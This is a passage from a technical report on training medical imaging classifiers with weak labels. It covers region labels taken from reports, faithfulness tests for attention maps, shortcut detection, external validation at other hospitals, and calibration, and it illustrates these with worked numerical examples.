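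These Dice scores cannot be compared with STAT's 0.137. Each of the classifier's labels covered one vertebra, and a radiologist had confirmed that the lesion was visible on the chosen slice of every malignant one. That is close to a slice-level label on an image about 5 cm wide. A model trained with one label for a scan of the whole spine would also have to learn which vertebra and slice contained the lesion. The method relied on each patient's lesion type as well, which Atad and colleagues inferred from the original cancer. Every test vertebra contained a lesion, so the test did not measure false alarms on healthy vertebrae.

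### Adding a few masks, or marks that already exist

A developer with many reports and a few hundred masks can train on both. Radiologists often cite the slice that shows a finding best, such as "series 3, image 20". In *Open-Ended CT Volume Segmentation with Weak Supervision from Language*, Subramanian, Yu and colleagues (2026) extracted 93,092 such references from about 244,000 chest CT reports. They treat the cited slice and its two neighbours as positive, ignore the next five slices on each side, and treat the rest as negative. If the report on the example scan cited slice 20, slices 19 to 21 would be positive, slices 14 to 18 and 22 to 26 would be ignored, and all others would be negative. These labels would all be correct, because the bleed covers slices 14 to 25. But a second bleed near the top of the head would be wrongly labelled negative.

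These references trained only the part of the model that decides whether a slice shows the finding, while the masks also trained it to draw outlines. With 250 masked scans, adding the references raised Dice by a relative 22 per cent, so a score of 0.20 would become 0.24. The gain was 8 per cent with 1,000 masked scans and within the margin of error with the full training set of nearly 2,900. The 22 per cent may be too high, because the mask-only runs with 250 and 500 scans had numerical failures and had to be restarted.

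Durugöl and colleagues gave 300 scans with masks, along with STAT's maps, to a segmentation network, which raised Dice on the 542 scans from 0.139 to 0.157. On the 50 scans used for the comparison with VoxTell, the network scored 0.127, slightly below the map alone. A few hundred masks may therefore do little to sharpen a coarse map.

Reports can also supervise outlines directly. R-Super, described in *Report Supervision* (2026), trains a segmentation network to produce tumour outlines that match the report's description. R-Super did better than two other ways of learning from the same reports. *RT-Super* (2026) adds a patient's earlier or later scans and images from different phases of contrast injection. This barely changed tumour detection but substantially improved the outlines when no masks were available.

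Hospitals may already have many region labels, because radiologists draw measurement lines and arrows while reading scans, and the image archive can store them. In *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT*, Church, Maqbool and colleagues (2026) matched these marks to sentences in the reports, for example by pairing a 1.1 cm line with "a 1 cm cyst". An existing segmentation model then expanded each mark into a three-dimensional outline. This produced 105,000 outlines from ten years of abdominal CTs at one institution, without extra work by radiologists.

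LocusCT, a model trained on these outlines, was tested on 240 cancer findings and 260 emergency findings. A finding counts as a hit if its Dice score is at least 0.1.

| Share of the 105,000 outlines used | Cancer findings: Dice / hit rate | Emergency findings: Dice / hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.267 / 0.458 | 0.282 / 0.562 |
| 30% | 0.382 / 0.550 | 0.409 / 0.681 |
| 100% | 0.495 / 0.725 | 0.490 / 0.773 |

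VoxTell, which had not trained on abdominal report sentences, had hit rates of 0.188 and 0.209. The test may favour LocusCT because the same automatic pipeline produced the test outlines, which radiologists then reviewed, sending faulty ones back for correction. On first review, 11.7 per cent of the cancer outlines and 16.9 per cent of the emergency ones needed correcting. Dice scores ranged from 0.685 for cysts to 0.202 for diverticulitis, a bowel inflammation with blurred edges. Radiologists mark what they consider important, so findings they rarely measure will be scarce in such data.

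### When to pay for region labels

Masks are worth paying for when the product has to measure disease, such as the volume of a haematoma or the growth of a tumour. Scan-level training rewards a map for a few strong points, and STAT's results show how far such a map can be from the lesion's outline. Masks are also worth paying for when lesions are smaller than the map's patches, because no threshold can recover a boundary finer than the grid.

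Teneggi and colleagues found that scan-level training performs comparably to slice-level training once there are roughly 5,000 labels or more, so a hospital with a few hundred scans may also get more from marking each one in detail. *Expert-level detection of acute intracranial hemorrhage on head computed tomography* reports accuracy comparable to that of radiologists after training on a fairly small set of scans with every bleed outlined. It argues that pixel-level labels suit haemorrhage because blood spreads in irregular shapes without clear edges.

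Unclear edges also make masks less reliable. If two radiologists agree as poorly as they did on lytic lesions, a mask drawn by one of them reflects only that person's judgement. The developer should first have two readers mark a sample of about 30 scans, and write a clearer definition if they disagree.

It also makes sense to look for existing masks before paying for new ones. For haemorrhage, *Strengthening deep-learning models for intracranial hemorrhage detection* describes AI-Hub, a Korean collection of 53,045 brain CTs from six university hospitals. Neuroradiologists outlined the bleeds in 7,013 of these scans.

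If the model only has to point to the disease, testing it takes much less work than if radiologists had to outline the disease in each scan. A radiologist can look at the model's highest-scoring point in each of 100 positive scans and say whether it lies on the disease. The developer should mix in points from a simple baseline, such as the brightest spot inside the skull or the highest-scoring point from another patient's scan, without telling the radiologist which are which. With 100 scans, a hit rate of 37 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

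## Testing whether the highlighted slices drove the prediction

A highlight can agree with the radiologist without being faithful, for example if it falls on the blood when the score comes mostly from a swollen scalp. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect what drove the prediction. In this example, a highlight on the scalp would be faithful but look wrong to a doctor.

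### Weight and contribution

Attention weights describe how much each slice contributes to the pooled vector, but not necessarily how much it contributes to the prediction, because the classifier can count a heavily weighted slice against disease. Researchers often read the weights as contributions to the prediction. Ilse and colleagues presented them as insight into each instance's contribution to the bag label, and *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline* (2026) describes them as the contribution of each slice to the pooled vector "and, consequently, to the final prediction".

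Suppose a scan has two slices and the classifier is linear. The scan's score is then the weighted average of the slices' scores, and the classifier predicts disease if the scan's score is above 0.

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Slice score | −1 | +5 |
| Contribution (weight × score) | −0.7 | +1.5 |

The total is +0.8, a probability of 0.69, so the model classifies the scan as positive. A doctor who opens slice A to find the disease, because it has the most attention, is looking at a slice that lowered the score.

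*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) examines this kind of error by checking whether each input affects the output in the direction its explanation weight implies. Some methods avoid the problem by giving signed scores. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes additive pooling, which gives each microscope patch a positive or negative score. With a linear classifier, multiplying each slice's weight by its score also gives a signed result.

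*Interpretable 2D Vision Models for 3D Medical Images* (2023) reports that on scans for pancreatic cancer and brain tumours, attention usually peaked in a relevant part of the body, but some of it also fell on background slices, which show nothing. Like padding, these slices add little evidence but take weight away from the others.

### What a weight means in a negative scan

Under the standard MIL assumption, a scan is negative when none of its slices shows disease. One slice with blood can therefore justify a positive prediction, but no small group of slices can justify a negative one, because ten clean slices in a 34-slice scan give no information about the other 24.

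The weights of a negative scan may therefore be close to arbitrary. If every clean slice has a score of −2, any set of weights gives the scan a score of −2, so training on the scan's label doesn't favor one set over another. Networks trained to detect diabetes from hospital discharge summaries showed a similar pattern. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that changing the weights greatly altered the output for patients with diabetes, but not for patients without it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained the same kind of network from several random starting points, and the weights for patients without diabetes varied widely between runs.

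For a negative scan, the highest slice score is more useful than the attention weights because it shows how close any slice came to being scored positive.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Those two papers are the main ones in a dispute that began with networks that process text. These networks use attention weights to pool word vectors, much as the networks in this report pool slice vectors.

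Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. They compared the weights with the effect of removing each word and with gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each word. They also shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and many predictions barely changed. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found them.

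Most of the negative results in "Attention is not Explanation" come from recurrent networks, in which each word's vector also carries information about the surrounding words. The paper also tests a simple encoder that processes each word separately. On sentences from film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.4 with the recurrent network and 0.69 with the simple encoder. Attention pooling over separately encoded slices resembles the simple encoder. TransMIL is closer to the recurrent network because it mixes information across slices before it computes the scan's score.

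Slice weights can agree perfectly with gradients without measuring how much each slice contributed to the score. With a linear classifier and fixed weights, the gradient of the scan's score with respect to slice *j*'s vector is *a*ⱼ**c**, where *a*ⱼ is the slice's weight and **c** is the same for every slice. Ranking slices by gradient size therefore gives the same order as ranking them by weight, and slice A would come first in both rankings even though it lowered the score.

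Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights from the vectors, so weights picked separately for each text do not come from any trained model. They also argued that attention is one possible explanation of a prediction, not the only one. In the example scan, moving all the weight from slices 14–19 to slices 20–25 might leave the score unchanged, and both highlights would fall on slices that show blood.

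They then trained complete networks to give the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, though these differed less from the originals than the freely chosen ones did. A simpler classifier guided by the alternative weights had an F1 of 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.905 for the original weights, and 0.503 on diabetes, compared with 0.753. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931).

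Another of their tests applies directly to CT. They retrained the network with all attention weights fixed to be equal, and on three of six tasks it did almost as well. They concluded that such tasks cannot settle the dispute, because the network does not need attention for them. Head CT looks like one of these tasks, since mean pooling classified whole scans as well as attention pooling did in the Tufts benchmark. A particular trained network may still depend heavily on its attention weights, and a developer can find out only by testing that network.

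### Changing the scan and measuring the score

Suppose each of the 12 slices with blood in the example scan has a slice score of 3 and a relevance score of 2, and each of the 22 clean slices has a slice score of −2 and a relevance score of 0. By construction, only the blood makes this scan positive. The table shows the results the usual tests would give with attention pooling and a linear classifier.

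| Change to the scan | Score | Probability of haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 | 0.88 |
| Remove slice 20 | 1.93 | 0.87 |
| Remove all 12 slices with blood | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| Remove 12 clean slices | 2.49 | 0.92 |
| Keep only slice 20 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| Shuffle the weights (average score) | −0.24 | 0.44 |

In a deletion test, the developer removes slices in order of importance and records the probability after each step. A faster fall in probability indicates a more faithful order. Removing a single slice can mislead, because its weight shifts to the remaining slices with blood. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith in which setting the highest attention weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged. The table shows that this can happen even when the attention is on the right evidence, so the developer should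 also remove slices in groups.

Removing slices also shortens the scan, and here removing 12 clean slices raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.92. The developer should therefore compare the effect of each deletion with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen slices.

Deletion also creates scans unlike any in the training data. The problem is mild for networks that encode each slice separately, since the vectors of the remaining slices do not change. However, smoothing and TransMIL would treat slices 13 and 26 as neighbours once the slices between them are gone. A 3D network cannot skip slices inside its volume, so the developer has to fill the gap, and the filling may affect the prediction.

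The reverse test keeps only the top slices and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Slices can pass this test even if they had little influence on the original score. When only one slice remains, its attention weight is always 1, so slice 20 would reach 0.95 even if the network had given it almost no weight in the full scan. The test is also not very informative for negative scans, because almost any group of clean slices gives a negative prediction.

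Replacing slices avoids the gap left by deleting them. The developer can swap slices 14 to 25 for slices from a healthy patient at the same height in the head. If the highlighted slices drove the prediction, the score should fall, and inserting them into the healthy scan should raise that scan's score. However, the donor scan may have a different scanner, slice thickness or noise level, and the network may respond to those differences. The developer can measure this effect by replacing normal slices in the patient's scan with normal slices from the same donor, which should hardly change the score.

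Shuffling the slice weights tests whether it matters which slices have them. If the probability doesn't change, the highlight cannot explain the prediction, though this may be because all the slice vectors are alike. A related check randomises the network's trained parameters and recomputes the map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some maps hardly change when this is done. A map that stays the same reflects the image or a built-in bias, such as one towards the middle slices, rather than what the network learned.

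Shapley values handle overlapping evidence better than single deletions because they average each slice's effect over every order of adding slices. In the two-slice scan, removing A raises the score from 0.8 to 5, and removing B lowers it to −1. If an empty scan scores 0, the Shapley value is −2.6 for A and +3.4 for B, which add up to the full scan's score of 0.8. But these values depend on the empty scan's score. If it were −6, A's value would be +0.4, and A would appear to support the diagnosis. So when Shapley values and attention contributions disagree, the developer needs to look closer before concluding that either is wrong.

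### Results from microscope slides and artificial data

Most recent tests of this kind use microscope slides, which researchers divide into thousands of patches. The evidence is often spread over far more patches in a slide than slices in a 34-slice scan, so the numbers below may not carry over to CT or MRI.

In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) call a group of patches sufficient if keeping only those patches preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing them changes it. They averaged the change in performance over nine datasets and nine networks.

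| How they chose the patches | Kept alone | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

By these measures, the most attended patches do better than random ones, but they are neither fully sufficient nor strictly necessary. The drop after removing them is small partly because other patches contain overlapping evidence. In the breast cancer dataset BRACS, Li and Su searched for small groups of patches that each preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. In 73 per cent of slides, they found at least two such groups that shared no patches. Removing one group leaves the other in place, so a removal test can make good evidence look irrelevant.

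The GCE-MIL row describes a different model, because the method trains the patch selector together with the classifier, so the classifier learns to rely on the selected patches. The method does not explain the predictions of a model that a hospital already uses, though it may be a good way to build a new one.

The same caution applies to *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026), which adds a selector to a TransMIL-style network and trains it so that a few patches are enough for a confident answer and the rest do not support the correct class. On slides showing one of two types of lung cancer, an average of about 8 of some 6,000 patches were enough to reach a probability of 0.90. With the selected patches suppressed, the probability of the correct type was 0.000, which means the network was nearly certain of the wrong type. If the remaining patches were uninformative, the probability should be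 closer to 0.5, so the training appears to have taught the network to give the wrong answer without its chosen patches. Jung and colleagues computed the number of patches needed only for ReaMIL, so it cannot be compared with ordinary attention.

In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained only a selector on top of an unchanged classifier. For TransMIL, the selector needed 32 to 56 per cent fewer patches than a ranking taken from the network itself to reach a probability of 0.9. For plain attention pooling, the selector could improve little on the attention ranking, which already needed close to the minimum number of patches. This is the best evidence here in favour of attention weights, but it shows only that the top patches are enough for the model, not that a pathologist would accept them.

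*CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) trains a second set of attention weights that must stay close to the first set but lead to a different prediction, so they should highlight the evidence against the diagnosis. Chraki and colleagues tested it on bags of handwritten digits, where the rule that defines the label also determines which digits support it and which refute it. In one task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4.

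| Task with consecutive digits | Supporting digits (AUPRC × 100) | Average for supporting and refuting digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Attention pooling | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Attention pooling, digits scored one at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 |

Ordinary attention was fairly good at finding digits that supported the label but poor at finding digits that refuted it, for which the researchers had to treat low attention as evidence against the label. Running each digit through the same network by itself made up much of the difference without retraining. However, the digit labels describe the true rule, so a network that learned a different rule could score badly even if its attention weights accurately reflected what drove its predictions.

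Chraki and colleagues removed patches from breast cancer slides in order of importance. Model confidence fell steadily with CAR-MIL but not with ordinary attention pooling. They ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two sets of weights and the attention-pooling network's patches by raw attention, so the ranking methods differed as well as the networks.

### A deletion test on breast MRI

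The closest equivalent on whole scans is the study by Poolpol and colleagues. Their network encodes each slice of a breast MRI separately, combines the encodings with a transformer, and classifies each breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared seven kinds of map on 116 test samples by removing small patches in order of importance, 5 per cent at a time. They scored each map by the network's average confidence over the whole removal, so lower is better.

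They removed patches in four ways: painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the lowest brightness in the scan, and blocking them in the transformer's attention calculation (masking).

| Map | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
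| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every map looks about as good as a random order. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the unusual images the patches create. The scores are consistent with that explanation, because a network that gave the same three probabilities to every scan would average 0.333. With masking, the maps clearly differ from a random order and from one another. A developer who used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

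With masking, the attention weights from the last layer scored 0.407, which was better than random but worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336 (lower is better). Unlike attention, Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged these maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, so part of its advantage came from using class-specific maps. Signed contributions similarly contain information that attention weights lack.

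The maps for malignant cases mostly highlighted the lesion, even where their deletion scores differed. On breasts without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout highlighted visibly different places. The network was right on only 57 per cent of the test samples, and the study covers one task and one design, so the ranking of the maps may not hold elsewhere, though the effect of the replacement method is likely to be more general. There seem to be no comparable tests of slice weights on CT.

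### Finding shortcuts from maps of many scans

A single map rarely reveals a shortcut, because an odd highlight may be a chance error. A pattern that recurs over hundreds of scans is harder to dismiss. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called OSCAR, and applies it to a network that detects Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, where the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex.

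They built the shortcut into the training data on purpose. Of 1,347 training scans, 859 came from healthy women and 459 from men with Alzheimer's disease. Only 21 came from healthy men and 8 from women with the disease, so sex alone predicted the label in 98 per cent of scans. The test then has four steps:

1. Train two more networks on data with a much more even mix. One detects Alzheimer's disease and serves as the baseline, and the other predicts sex.
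2. Make a Grad-CAM map of every test scan with each of the three networks, and align the maps to an atlas that divides the brain into 95 regions.
3. Rank the regions in each map by their average value, and take each region's median rank over all the test scans. Each network then has one ranking of the 95 regions.
4. Remove from the suspect network's ranking and from the sex network's ranking whatever the baseline's ranking can predict, and calculate the correlation between the remainders.

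A high correlation means that, compared with the baseline, the suspect network shifts toward the regions that help to predict sex. The correlation was 0.89 on the brain scans. In similar experiments on face photographs and chest radiographs, it fell as Achara and colleagues added training images that broke the link between the label and sex.

Achara and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict sex from the networks' internal features. It reached an AUROC of 0.793 for the suspect network and 0.756 for the baseline, so both networks' features contained information about sex. OSCAR is better than this simpler test at showing which network's highlights follow that information.

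But 0.89 comes from an extreme, artificial imbalance, and a weaker shortcut in ordinary hospital data would be harder to detect. The developer must name the suspected attribute in advance and know its value for each scan, so OSCAR would miss a shortcut nobody thought of, such as a head support. OSCAR also depends on faithful maps and aligned scans, and it can miss a shortcut that affects only some patients, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge.

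A ranking of regions also cannot identify shortcuts that have no distinct location. If men and women differ in the same region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, the ranking cannot show whether the network uses the sex difference or the shrinkage. Scanner noise affects the whole image, and slice count belongs to no region. To find shortcuts like these, the developer has to change the scan itself, as in the test of slice thickness.

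## Testing the model on scans from other hospitals

In external validation, the developer runs the unchanged model on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. These scans differ from the training scans in many ways at once, including some that nobody anticipated, so they can expose shortcuts that the developer would not think to look for when altering a hospital's own scans.

### Setting up the test

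Patients often have several scans, so the developer should put all of a patient's scans in either the training set or the test set. Harvey and colleagues report that ADNI1, one of the Alzheimer's collections in the Tufts benchmark, has 2,294 MRI scans from only 639 patients. If a random 80 per cent of such scans go into the training set and one of a patient's four scans lands in the test set, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set. The network could then score well by recognising the patient's brain.

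Developers should also keep all scans from some hospitals out of training and use them for testing. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) used chest scans from four centres to detect COVID-19. In its training set, 19 per cent of the scans from one centre showed the disease, compared with about 52 per cent at each of the others. A network that recognises that centre's scanner can label all of its scans negative and be right about four times out of five. This shortcut raises the test score under a random split, because the test scans come from the same scanner, but not under a split by hospital. With several hospitals, developers can train the model once for each, leaving out a different one each time. The resulting range of scores is more informative than a single one.

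Duplicates can put the same scan in both the training and test sets, even when the split is careful. Harvey and colleagues found one scan on both sides of the split in a popular RSNA subset, but other duplicates are easier to miss. BHX reuses the CQ500 scans, so neither is an independent test for a model trained on the other. Pretraining can also expose a model to test scans. The encoder that Durugöl and colleagues used for STAT was pretrained on the images in STOIC, a French COVID-19 collection, though without labels or reports. It was not pretrained on MosMed, another COVID-19 collection, so STAT's AUROC of 95.0 (out of 100) on MosMed is better evidence of how it performs on new scans than its 84.4 on STOIC.

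The developer then locks everything that could affect the results. Dahal and Lo locked their list of organ measurements, the rules for filling in missing values, the scaling constants and the classifier's coefficients before they ran their abdominal CT model on outside scans. A network trained with scan-level labels also needs a fixed rule for choosing slices and a fixed threshold. If the developer changes any of these after seeing the outside results, those scans become development data, and the developer needs scans from another hospital for the test.

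The developer should refit the model only after testing it on the outside scans, and should report the refitted model's result separately. The outside set also has to be large enough to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a model finds 34 of 36 haemorrhages, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 98 per cent.

### Results on chest and abdominal CT

The most common way to test chest CT models on scans from another hospital is to train them on CT-RATE, from Turkey, and test them on RAD-ChestCT, from Duke University in the United States. Durugöl and colleagues collected published scores for 13 models that can detect a finding given its name. All 13 did worse on RAD-ChestCT, by 5.5 to 12.9 points of AUROC. The table shows six of these models and STAT.

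| Model | CT-RATE | RAD-ChestCT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.2 |
| COLIPRI | 78.5 | 73.0 | 5.5 |
| GreenRFM | 84.8 | 78.0 | 6.8 |
| GLINT-CT | 85.0 | 78.9 | 6.1 |
| ARC-CT | 85.5 | 73.4 | 12.1 |
| Spectrum | 85.6 | 72.7 | 12.9 |
| STAT | 87.7 | 82.8 | 4.9 |

Spectrum ranked first of the 13 models on CT-RATE but ninth on RAD-ChestCT. A hospital that chose a model by its CT-RATE score would have picked Spectrum, although eight others did better on RAD-ChestCT.

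For most of these models, the average covers 18 findings on CT-RATE but 16 on RAD-ChestCT, which can distort the size of the loss. Over the 16 findings that both collections label, STAT's average on CT-RATE is 87.0, so its loss is 4.2 points instead of 4.9. A small loss also doesn't mean that a model performs well. The network that Durugöl and colleagues trained on whole reports scored 63.5 on CT-RATE and 65.3 on RAD-ChestCT, so it lost nothing but was poor at both.

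The average does not show the large differences between findings. STAT's AUROC for pleural effusion fell only slightly, from 98.1 to 96.5. It dropped from 86.6 to 67.3 for lung opacity and rose from 84.9 to 93.4 for emphysema. A hospital that wants to detect one finding should look at the result for that finding on scans from other hospitals.

In their own comparison, Damron and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a classifier on 4,942 CT-RATE scans. They tested the classifier on 992 other CT-RATE scans and then, unchanged, on 360 scans from RAD-ChestCT. Finally, they kept the encoder, trained a new classifier on other RAD-ChestCT scans and tested again, which shows how much performance this recovers.

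| Encoder | CT-RATE | RAD-ChestCT, unchanged | RAD-ChestCT, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALE-CT-2S | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.739 |
| DALE-CT-0 | 0.806 | 0.595 | 0.748 |
| DALE-CT-0-L | 0.816 | 0.628 | 0.757 |
| COLIPRI-CRM | 0.848 | 0.747 | 0.798 |

DALE-CT-2S's score fell by 0.200, and the new classifier recovered a little over half of that. Damron and colleagues conclude that the encoder's features were adaptable and that the old classifier did not suit the new hospital. This is plausible, but the new classifier could also have learned Duke's label definitions, its patient mix and any shortcuts in its scans. The score of 0.739 comes from a model adapted to Duke, so a third hospital could not expect the same result.

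The three DALE-CT encoders differ in their pretraining. Damron and colleagues trained DALE-CT-2S to predict masks of organs and lung findings. They did not train DALE-CT-0 and DALE-CT-0-L to do this, but they used masks to centre most of the smaller training crops for both, so no DALE-CT result comes from scan-level labels alone. Mask prediction helped on CT-RATE but gave no advantage on RAD-ChestCT after the refit, where the differences are within the margin of error. DALE-CT-0-L had about 11 times as many pretraining scans, from 32 collections, but without the refit it did only slightly better than DALE-CT-2S, perhaps because its classifier had been trained only on CT-RATE.

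On abdominal CT, how much performance dropped depended on where the outside scans came from. Dahal and Lo compared their classifier, which uses organ measurements, with a network that averages slice vectors and trains on scan-level labels. The classifier scored 0.897 on Merlin, the collection it trained on, 0.877 at another institution and 0.780 on AMOS, a public collection. The network scored 0.880, 0.857 and 0.756. The three collections label 22, 21 and 8 findings, respectively. On the eight findings they share, the classifier scored 0.884, 0.864 and 0.780, and the network 0.865, 0.841 and 0.756. Both lost about 0.02 at the other institution and over 0.10 on AMOS, so testing only at the other institution would have underestimated the drop on AMOS.

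### Results on head CT

Head CT models trained on RSNA scans have generalised better to scans from other hospitals. Teneggi and colleagues tested their networks, trained with scan-level or slice-level labels, without changes on CQ500 (436 scans, 49 per cent with haemorrhage) and CT-ICH (75 scans, 48 per cent).

| Training labels | RSNA, held out | CQ500 | CT-ICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-level | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.954 |
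| Slice-level | 0.961 | 0.901 | 0.924 |

The scan-trained network did at least as well on both outside datasets, so there is no sign that scan-level labels made it more fragile, but the evidence that they made it more robust is weak. The difference on CQ500 could easily be chance (p = 0.147). On CT-ICH, p was 0.032, but the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.064. CT-ICH has 36 positive and 39 negative scans, which form 1,404 positive-negative pairs, so the lead of 0.030 comes from about 42 pairs.

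How the networks score a scan may also matter more than the labels. The slice-trained network takes the highest slice score, so an unfamiliar artefact on a single slice can push a healthy scan to the top of the ranking. Attention pooling bases the score on more slices. Averaging the slice-trained network's highest few scores would test whether this difference explains the gap.

Prospective tests, which follow new patients as they arrive, are rarer. In *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism*, Alis, Alis and colleagues (2022) connected a haemorrhage model to the image archive of a hospital that had supplied no training data. Over six months, three radiologists who did not see the model's answers judged 452 emergency scans, of which 167 showed haemorrhage. The model detected 161 of these (96.4 per cent) and raised 12 false alarms in the other 285 scans, a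 specificity of 95.8 per cent.

This is good evidence that a head CT model can work at a new hospital, but it is little evidence about scan-level training, because neuroradiologists had labelled the training scans slice by slice. The 49,968 training scans came from four centres. The AUROC was 0.998 on validation scans from a fifth centre and 0.961 at the new hospital. Performance fell much more for some kinds of bleed. The model wrongly reported subarachnoid haemorrhage, which lies in the grooves on the brain's surface, in 0.9 per cent of scans without it at the fifth centre and 13.9 per cent at the new hospital.

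Other models have done far worse. *Acute Stroke Classification Using Asymmetric Data Standardization* (2026) reports that average F1 across the classes fell to between 58 and 62 per cent in multicentre tests. For haemorrhage, sensitivity was 71 per cent, but precision (the share of alarms that are correct) was only 45 to 49 per cent. The paper suggests that the models mistook scanner noise and artefacts for bright blood.

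### Why the score falls

A lower score at another hospital can have at least four causes, and they call for different responses.

One difference between hospitals is the scanner and how it is used, including the slice thickness and the timing of the contrast dye. Most Merlin scans show the abdomen in the portal venous phase, about a minute after the injection, while AMOS is more varied. Dahal and Lo suspect that this explains much of the drop in performance on AMOS. The drop was especially large for kidney cysts, which stand out by their contrast with the surrounding tissue. This explanation is easy to test by scoring the AMOS scans separately by phase. If the model does as well on the portal venous scans as it does on Merlin's, the protocol is the cause.

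A difference in case mix, the kinds of patient and disease a hospital sees, can lower a model's score even on an identical scanner. Dahal and Lo's classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 on Merlin for gallstones that contain calcium, which are bright on CT, and 0.55 for those that do not. If the negative scans are the same, the AUROC for all gallstones is the average of the two, weighted by the number of patients with each kind. The same model would therefore score 0.89 overall at a hospital where 80 per cent of the stones contain calcium and 0.72 where 40 per cent do. The remedy is to report results by kind and size of disease, as well as overall.

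If two hospitals define a label differently, a model can look better or worse than it is. To check for this, one radiologist can label a sample of scans from both hospitals using the same written definition, without knowing which hospital each scan came from.

A threshold can stop working at a new hospital even if the model still ranks scans equally well. Suppose the model's scores, before conversion to probabilities, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1.28 for healthy scans and 1.28 for scans with haemorrhage. With a threshold of 0, sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, and the AUROC is 0.965. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.5, the AUROC stays the same and sensitivity rises to 96 per cent, but specificity drops to 78 per cent, so false alarms more than double. This change would not show up in a paper that reports only the AUROC at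 the outside hospital.

Damron and colleagues' results may show the same problem. On RAD-ChestCT, the unchanged DALE-CT-2S and a version that learned to predict only organ masks had almost the same AUROC (0.625 and 0.628), but their F1 scores, which depend on a threshold, were 0.189 and 0.349.

### What an alarm means when the disease is rarer

Even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same at a new hospital, a larger share of its positive results will be false if the disease is less common there. In the RSNA collection, 8,882 of 21,744 scans, or 41 per cent, show haemorrhage. At a hospital that scans many patients with headaches or minor falls, the rate might be 5 per cent. The table shows the results of a model with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity on 1,000 scans at each rate.

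| | 41% have haemorrhage | 5% have haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with haemorrhage | 410 | 50 |
| Haemorrhages found | 369 | 45 |
| False alarms | 59 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 86% | 32% |
| Share of "no haemorrhage" answers that are right | 93% | 99.4% |

When 5 per cent of scans show the condition, two out of three of the model's alarms are false. For 86 per cent of its alarms to be correct at that rate, its specificity would have to be about 99.2 per cent. Alis and colleagues tested their model at a hospital where 36.9 per cent of scans showed the condition, and 93 per cent of its alarms were correct. At a rate of 5 per cent, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 55 per cent would be correct.

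The same precision can also correspond to different false alarm rates, depending on the proportion of scans that are positive. The stroke models had a precision of 45 per cent and a sensitivity of 71 per cent. Their false alarm rate would be 29 per cent if a quarter of the scans showed haemorrhage, but only about 10 per cent if a tenth did. Readers don't have to guess when researchers report specificity and the number of positive scans.

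### Recalibration

A model is well calibrated if, among the scans it scores at about 0.8, about 80 per cent show the disease. A high AUROC does not guarantee this, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the scans.

Geysels, Van Calster and colleagues, in *Calibration in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested how the choice of pooling affects calibration. They used 8,824 ovarian ultrasound images, rather than CT or MRI scans, from 1,457 patients at 11 centres, with one label (benign or malignant) per patient. They held out one centre, or a group of small ones, at a time for testing. They grouped patients with similar predictions and measured calibration error as the average gap between the predicted probability of malignancy and the actual share of malignant cases in each group.

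| Method | AUROC, new centres | Calibration error, new centres | Calibration error, same centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the images' scores | 0.863 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Highest image score | 0.861 | 0.144 | 0.172 |
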